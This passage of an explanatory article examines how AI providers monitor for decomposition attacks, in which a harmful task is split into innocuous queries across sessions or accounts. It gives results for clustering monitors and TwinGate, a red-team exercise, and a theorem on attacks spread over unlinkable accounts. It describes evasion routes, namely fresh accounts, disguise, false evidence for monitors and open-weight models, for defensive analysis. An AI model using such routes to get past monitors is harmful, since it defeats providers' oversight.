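2. An embedding model turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar content.
3. The system compares the vector with the average vector of each existing cluster of conversations. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
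4. The cluster stores its suspicious conversations, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by score.
5. If the request is suspicious but not enough to refuse outright, or if its cluster has collected enough evidence from other sessions, a second monitor reads it together with the cluster's most suspicious entries. This monitor allows or refuses the request.

A cluster has enough evidence when it contains a minimum number of suspicious conversations and their highest scores add up to more than a set limit. If the limit were 2, five conversations scoring 0.45 each could trigger a review, although none would look alarming alone.

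Grouping a million past conversations into 10,000 clusters would cut the comparisons for each request from a million to 10,000. Only a few requests reach the second monitor, so there is hardly any extra delay for about 99 percent of the traffic.

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid 50 attack tasks in benign traffic from coding agents and web chats. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a benign conversation counted as a false positive if it contained a refusal. The results are in percent:

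| Benign traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attack traffic | Standard | 75.0 | 2.72 |
| 10 times | With clusters | 81.1–87.2 | 2.35–3.09 |
| 100 times | Standard | 55 | 1.47 |
| 100 times | With clusters | 65.8 | 1.47 |
| 100 times | Standard | 85.0 | 9.01 |
| 100 times | With clusters | 85.0 | 4.30 |

At 85 percent recall, the clusters cut false positives by more than half. At the stricter setting of 1.47 percent, they caught 11 percentage points more of the 50 campaigns. That is a difference of only five or six campaigns, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Brown and colleagues report that it narrows as benign traffic becomes very large.

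The monitor with clusters also acted sooner, by one measure of detection time. With 100 times as much benign traffic, attackers got through 25.4 harmful steps before a refusal, compared with 37.2 under the standard monitor. This measure counts a missed campaign at its full length, so some of the improvement comes from catching more campaigns rather than catching the same ones earlier. A refusal after 25 steps would still come too late to stop an attack that needs only a dozen answers.

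Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and clusters, and they made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They found that related requests sometimes ended up in different clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues revised the algorithm to reduce both problems.

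During the exercise, the monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82 percent) in which attackers tried to mislead the second monitor with false evidence, and all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation. The paper gives no total for attacks spread over several accounts, but it reports that the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. The same happened with ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variants of a jailbreak even when they switch accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard at disguise can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

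### Matching requests by purpose

Clustering by content works best when the pieces of an attack resemble each other, for example because they all concern the same program. The questions in the robot analogy have little in common except their purpose. Liao and colleagues trained a small model to find queries that serve the same task. It learned to place subquestions from the same task closer together than subquestions from different tasks. When a new query arrives, the small model retrieves the closest earlier queries from a bank. A guard model then infers what task the new and retrieved queries serve and classifies that task as harmful or harmless.

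Liao and colleagues tested the retrieval model on subquestions from DecomposedHarm that another model had reworded. For each subquestion, the first ten results included, on average, 64.9 percent of the others from the same task. The figure was 53.0 percent before the special training and 58.8 percent for a general-purpose model more than 25 times as large.

Llama 3.1 8B, used as the guard, recognised 49.5 percent of harmful cases when given one retrieved query and 76.5 percent when given five. When the researchers bypassed retrieval and gave it five queries that did belong to the same task, it recognised 77.5 percent, so better retrieval alone would hardly have helped. About 9 percent of the guard's "harmful" verdicts were wrong, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 7 percent if half the test queries belonged to harmful tasks.

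They also hid the test queries among 50,000 real ones from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The top result was a true companion for 95.7 percent of the queries. This fell to 77.2 percent when they added five look-alikes for each test query, which were similar queries with different purposes. In the hardest version, none of the five retrieval models they compared exceeded 62.2 percent on queries from harmful tasks. Unrelated queries reduced accuracy much less than look-alikes did, and a large provider's records would contain far more than five look-alikes for most questions.

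In all these tests, the bank already held every other piece of the task, including pieces that an attacker would send later. A real monitor has to decide before all the pieces have arrived.

TwinGate, the system by Sun, Li and colleagues, judges requests in the order they arrive, without using information about who sent them. It produces two vectors for each request. The first represents what the text says, and the second comes from a model trained to group the pieces of a malicious task. If a request nearly repeats an earlier one, TwinGate reuses the earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the second vector is close enough to that of any earlier request, so the first piece of an attack normally gets through. In one test, the first block came at piece 2.65 on average.

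TwinGate blocked at least one piece in more than 76 percent of the malicious tasks, with a false-positive rate below 0.2 percent. Blocking one piece doesn't always stop an attack, but Sun, Li and colleagues also ran live attacks in which the attacker could retry after a failure. TwinGate cut the attacker's success rate from about 99 percent to 9 percent, and to at most 18 percent when the attacker knew how TwinGate worked and adapted to it. Failed attempts stayed in TwinGate's memory, which made later ones easier to recognise.

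These results are impressive for a system that has no information about who sent each request. But the malicious tasks came from collections of harmful prompts, and the benign requests came from general instruction datasets. TwinGate could therefore have kept its false-positive rate low partly by detecting unusual topics.

### False alarms at a large provider

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, ten attack campaigns are active on its service, and the clustering monitor performs as it did when it refused something in 1.47 percent of benign conversations. It would catch six or seven campaigns and refuse something in about 147,000 benign conversations. Almost every flag would be wrong because attacks are so rare. Having people check the flags first, at five minutes each, would take 12,250 hours a day, or about 1,500 full-time reviewers.

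TwinGate's wrongful-block rate is per request, which makes it look seven times better than the clustering monitor's. If errors are independent, a ten-request conversation has about a 2 percent chance of at least one wrongful block, which is no better than the clustering monitor's rate.

Both rates also come from mostly ordinary traffic, not the matched benign requests that Sun and colleagues consider the difficult cases. The clustering monitor's test policy forbids exploit tasks like those in security competitions, and according to the monitor's instructions, the policy can block legitimate defensive work. Security professionals would probably trigger a disproportionate share of the false alarms.

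Some flags are harder to classify. Pramod and colleagues created versions of their transcripts in which the agent refuses the first harmful step. With most of the models they tried, monitors that judge the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48 percent of these versions. The researchers count these flags as false positives because no harm followed. A provider looking for attackers might still want to know about such users, though interrupting them would achieve little.

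At these rates, a large provider couldn't reasonably refuse every flagged request. It could use the flags to choose which conversations get a slower automatic check, or apply a monitor only to a small, risky part of its traffic. It could also raise the thresholds until reviewers can handle every flagged case, and accept missing more campaigns. Liao and colleagues present their method as a tool for monitoring and triage, not a complete defence.

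### What the provider has to keep

A monitor for one conversation needs no lasting records, but to follow users across conversations or compare accounts, a provider has to keep requests it might otherwise delete and search them for signs of wrongdoing. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor a surveillance mechanism, which describes these wider monitors especially well.

The buffer stores relatively little text for each user, but it keeps the 30 prompts that look most suspicious, even if the user is harmless. If a nurse has asked 400 questions, the reviewing model might receive only the 30 about overdoses and poisons, without the other 370 that would explain them.

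Comparing accounts also means judging people partly by what strangers have asked. In the clustering monitor, the second model reads excerpts from several users' conversations together, and it may refuse one user's request because of what the others asked. A database audit can have the same effect. Users can't see the other conversations, so they can't point out a mistaken connection. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their method could combine unrelated queries into an apparently harmful plan and block innocent people.

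Storing vectors instead of text, as TwinGate does, exposes less about users. But a vector good enough to group requests by purpose still records roughly what the user wanted.

Deleting records sooner protects users but makes slow attacks harder to detect. One 40-gigabyte graphics processor can hold about 6 million requests in TwinGate's memory, or about an hour of traffic at the system's top speed of 1,700 requests per second. Sun, Li and colleagues found that merging similar requests let TwinGate work nearly as well with room for only a quarter of the traffic, so the same memory could cover about four hours. More hardware could extend this further, but they consider indefinite storage both impractical and incompatible with privacy principles.

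To catch someone who asks one question a week, a provider would have to keep months of its customers' requests in searchable form. It would also need rules on consent, how long to keep the records, and which employees may search them. Police and thieves would also be interested in records showing who has asked about pathogens or explosives.

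## What if the queries come from accounts that cannot be linked?

If an attacker spreads the pieces over accounts with no visible connection, a provider can't reliably stop the attack without also refusing many honest users who ask for the same things. Sun and colleagues proved a version of this claim in August 2026 and tested it on ten monitoring policies. A provider can partly change the conditions the proof assumes, for example by checking its customers' identities.

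### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose three new accounts each ask for a different function, and the three functions together make a piece of malware. The accounts could belong to one attacker who will combine the answers, or to three unconnected programmers who each need one function. The provider would have the same records in either case, including the wording, accounts and times, so any rule based on those records would treat the requests the same way. A rule that allows all three would let the attacker succeed, and a rule that refuses one would also deny help to a programmer.

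Sun and colleagues prove that analysing the records more thoroughly can't reveal who pools the answers. This holds whether the provider converts the requests into vectors, has another model summarise them, or inspects the answers before sending them, because all of these calculations start from the same records.

The provider therefore can't be certain which world it is in, but the two are not necessarily equally likely. If hardly anyone needed A, B or C, three such requests in one afternoon would be suspicious. The problem is much harder when many honest people want the same functions.

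### How many honest requests must the provider refuse?

Sun and colleagues calculate the best that any rule could do if the attacker asks for each piece once. They assume that nothing the provider can see distinguishes the attacker's request for a piece from the matched benign requests for it. The lowest achievable success rate for the attacker is then

attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

B is the average number of matched benign requests that the provider refuses during one attack campaign. D is the number it would have to refuse to stop every task. D equals the total number of requests that honest users make for the piece of each task that the fewest of them request.

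For example, suppose one task needs three pieces, for which there are 10, 4 and 25 honest requests. Withholding any piece stops the task, so the provider withholds the second and refuses four honest requests. If the least popular piece of another task has six honest requests, stopping both tasks means refusing 10, so D is 10. A provider willing to refuse five on average can halve the attacker's success rate by tossing a coin for each campaign to decide whether to refuse every request for the two chosen pieces or refuse nothing. No rule can do better, because the provider must refuse each honest request for a piece with the same probability as the attacker's request for it.

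The researchers' test set has 91 tasks made up of 365 functions. With one matched benign request per function, the provider must refuse one benign request to block each task, so D is 91. Stopping every attack therefore means refusing 25 percent of the 365 benign requests, because a task has about four functions on average and the provider has to withhold one of them.

For the 11,393 matched requests actually collected, the number of refusals needed falls to 1,998, or 17.5 percent, because the provider can withhold the less popular functions. If it refused only 1 percent of matched requests, it could at best lower the attacker's success rate to about 94 percent. The provider also needs fewer refusals when tasks have pieces in common, since one refusal can then disrupt several tasks. When 80 percent of the functions were shared, it needed to refuse 13.4 percent of requests.

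### When honest users come back

A provider can do much better if honest users return under accounts it recognises and the attacker doesn't. It can refuse a new account's first request for a chosen function and allow that account's later requests. A returning customer is refused only once, while an attacker who uses a new account for each piece never gets the withheld function.

In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tested, all the honest requests for a function came from one stable group of accounts. This rule then stopped every single-attempt attack by refusing about 0.8 percent of matched requests (91 of 11,393, or one per task). When every honest user also arrived through a new account, the same protection required refusing 17.5 percent. When the researchers spread the honest requests at random over up to 256 groups and limited refusals to 1 percent, the typical success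 rate for attackers was 80 percent.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows which arrangement most resembles real traffic. The rule also disadvantages new users, who may have opened an account because they needed that function.

### Ten policies

Sun and colleagues counted a policy as usable only if it refused at most 1 percent of matched requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. One of the ten policies was a baseline that refused nothing. Eight were defences a provider could build, including adaptations of TwinGate and of the clustering monitor described earlier. The tenth had an exact list of which function each request would supply, an unrealistic advantage.

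The table shows the results, in percent, for attackers who made one attempt. The new families are groups of tasks the researchers had not used to build or adjust the defences.

| Policy | Main test: attacks succeeding | Main test: matched requests refused | New families: attacks succeeding | New families: matched requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Word-based classifier | 94.6 | 1.3 | 100 | 0 |
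| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Clusters of similar requests | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
| Judge with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
| Judge with a log of requested capabilities | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Matching to known functions | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
| Exact log across all accounts | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

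Every policy that stayed within the limits let at least 97.6 percent of attacks succeed. In other arrangements, a few policies stayed within the limits and stopped most single attempts, but repeated attempts removed that protection.

Even with an exact log, the provider has no good option. When the researchers used one log for all accounts, it stopped every attack but also blocked more than a fifth of matched requests, because requests from unrelated users often completed a forbidden set by coincidence. Keeping a separate log for each account blocked no honest requests, but it also failed to stop any attacks because the attacker never used the same account twice.

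The other results are weaker evidence about the systems that the policies imitate. Four of the policies relied on a model with only 2 billion parameters, because the researchers found a larger one too expensive. The model received only the first 400 characters of each request, a small fraction of the typical length. The TwinGate adaptation also used only a small part of each request, though correcting this didn't produce a usable policy. Better versions might recognise the pieces more often, but the theorem's limit would still apply to them, as it did to the exact log, which recognised the pieces perfectly.

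### What the result assumes

In the tests, which used the synthetic programming tasks described earlier, attackers' requests looked like everyone else's and attackers could open new accounts for free. If only a few people have an honest reason to request one piece of a task, as may be true of some work with pathogens, D could be small enough for the provider to refuse them all or check each one.

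The provider also chooses the limit on refusals. It might accept refusing a quarter of matched requests for a short list of catastrophic tasks. That rate would be harder to accept for a longer list, which would cover more ordinary programming.

### Are real accounts unlinkable?

Attackers often leave more links between their accounts than the theorem assumes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it still traced the campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In some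 cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Evidence can also come from outside the service. OpenAI (2025) banned several accounts used to develop malware and concluded that one Russian-speaking operator probably ran them. It tied the accounts to criminal groups partly through posts in a Telegram channel.

But the campaigns against Claude averaged more than 650 exchanges per account. Someone who asks five questions from five accounts leaves far fewer payments and timestamps to compare. The reseller's network also shows how easily attackers could get accounts, since a new account replaced each one Anthropic banned.

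### Identity verification

A provider could require each account to belong to one verified person. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a process close to this, in which a person shows a government-issued identity document, sometimes with a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. However, OpenAI asks for this only for certain products, features, models or programmes, and people who fail keep the access they already had. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks for a few uses and as part of routine reviews. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that Anthropic has not said what share of users will be checked.

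How much identity verification helps against decomposition attacks depends on what triggers the check. If only suspicious questions trigger it, the attacker's ordinary-looking questions will go through unchecked. If a provider requires verification for any use of its strongest model, every question that needs that model has to come from a verified account. Even then, several verified people could pool their answers, and an attacker might use stolen documents or a company account that many employees share.

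The identity checks also create a privacy risk. Persona, which runs Anthropic's checks, holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic says it does not copy the images or train models on them, but that it can view the records when necessary and may have to disclose identity data in response to a valid legal request. Keeping the images off Anthropic's own systems leaves less to steal there, but it concentrates sensitive documents at Persona. ID Tech Wire reports that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about such concentration, and that privacy advocates object to AI platforms collecting identity data from millions of people. If a provider also kept searchable records of old prompts, it could connect a legal name to every question that person had asked about explosives.

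Some honest people can't pass identity checks. OpenAI accepts documents only from supported countries and rejects digital identity cards. It doesn't manually override a failed result or give further details about the decision. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries and lets people who keep failing ask for help. Someone whose passport has expired could be locked out by either company unless they had another valid document.

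Sun and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which could in principle let someone prove that they hold only one account without revealing their name. Neither company's instructions mention this option.

### Making new accounts expensive

A provider can also make extra accounts harder to get without learning who owns them. OpenAI lets people use a phone number for verification up to three times, so an attacker who wanted five accounts would need two numbers.

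Charging for accounts deters large operations more than small ones. If each account cost $20, a network of 20,000 would cost $400,000, but five accounts would cost $100. That is little to pay for a forbidden result, and a fee high enough to stop a small attacker would also exclude many students and hobbyists. The provider could instead make new accounts wait before they can use sensitive capabilities. More of the honest users would then have a recognisable history when they gained access, but the wait would delay honest newcomers.

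Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says are the routes fraudsters exploit most often. These routes presumably exist to make access easier, so stricter checks may hinder some of the people the routes were meant to help.

### Approval for particular uses

Approving accounts can help a provider recognise honest requests. In the case with 11,393 matched requests, the provider had to refuse 1,998 to stop every attack. If 80 percent of those 1,998 came from approved accounts and the attacker had no such accounts, the provider would need to refuse only about 400, or 3.5 percent of all matched requests.

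OpenAI's trusted access programme for security work, mentioned earlier, is called Daybreak. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access and a specialised security model. Many defenders had been facing high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and the change responded to that complaint.

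OpenAI limits approved users to systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and forbids them to resell access or extend it to outsiders. The rules for individual applicants put independent researchers at a disadvantage. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. They can normally apply only for the lower level, and meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

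An attacker can still get harmless-looking pieces under Daybreak, because people without approval can get help with ordinary tasks such as reviewing and patching code. A ban on reselling access also doesn't stop an approved user from passing on answers.

A provider could instead limit what people do with the answers. Sun and colleagues suggest restricted tools and sandboxes, which are sealed environments for running programs. If code could run only inside the provider's sandbox, the attacker would have to assemble the program where the provider could inspect it. But many honest programmers need to use the code elsewhere, so this would suit only some services.

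### Pieces sent to different companies

When an attacker sends the pieces of a task to different companies, verifying identities doesn't help unless the companies compare their records. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share some information under a voluntary agreement they signed in March 2025 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the agreement covers vulnerabilities in models, threats such as attempts at unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, which includes improving their monitoring and profiling attackers.

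The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. They have also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. The guidance and test data could help each company decide how much detail to give in a single answer.

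To reconnect the pieces, the companies would need to compare customers' ordinary requests, and none of this sharing does that. If each company reported only the customers it already suspected, none would report an attacker who had sent each of them one harmless question. Sharing is more useful once an attacker makes a mistake and is caught by other means. Anthropic, for example, can then give other companies the attacker's network addresses or payment details, and they can search their own past records for them. Anthropic says it shared technical indicators of the distillation campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

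Pooling customers' requests across companies would make the privacy problems much worse, because each company's competitors could see what its customers ask. If one provider wrongly flagged a researcher, that researcher might also lose access to all the others. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that legal uncertainty about what companies may share can undermine the exchange, and that companies share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. The agreement also leaves out xAI and every Chinese developer, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies.

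### Open-weight models

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider sees the requests, so none of these measures apply. The defence in the theorem, which withholds one piece of each task, also fails if an open-weight model can supply that piece. The provider then turns away honest users without stopping the attack. To prevent this, the provider would have to withhold a piece that only safeguarded models can supply. Some tasks may have no such piece, and in others many more people may have an honest need for it.

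Anthropic warns that models trained on Claude's answers are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, and that releasing these models openly would spread their capabilities further. As open-weight models improve, identity checks and account fees will hinder attackers on fewer tasks, but honest customers will still have to go through the checks and pay the fees.
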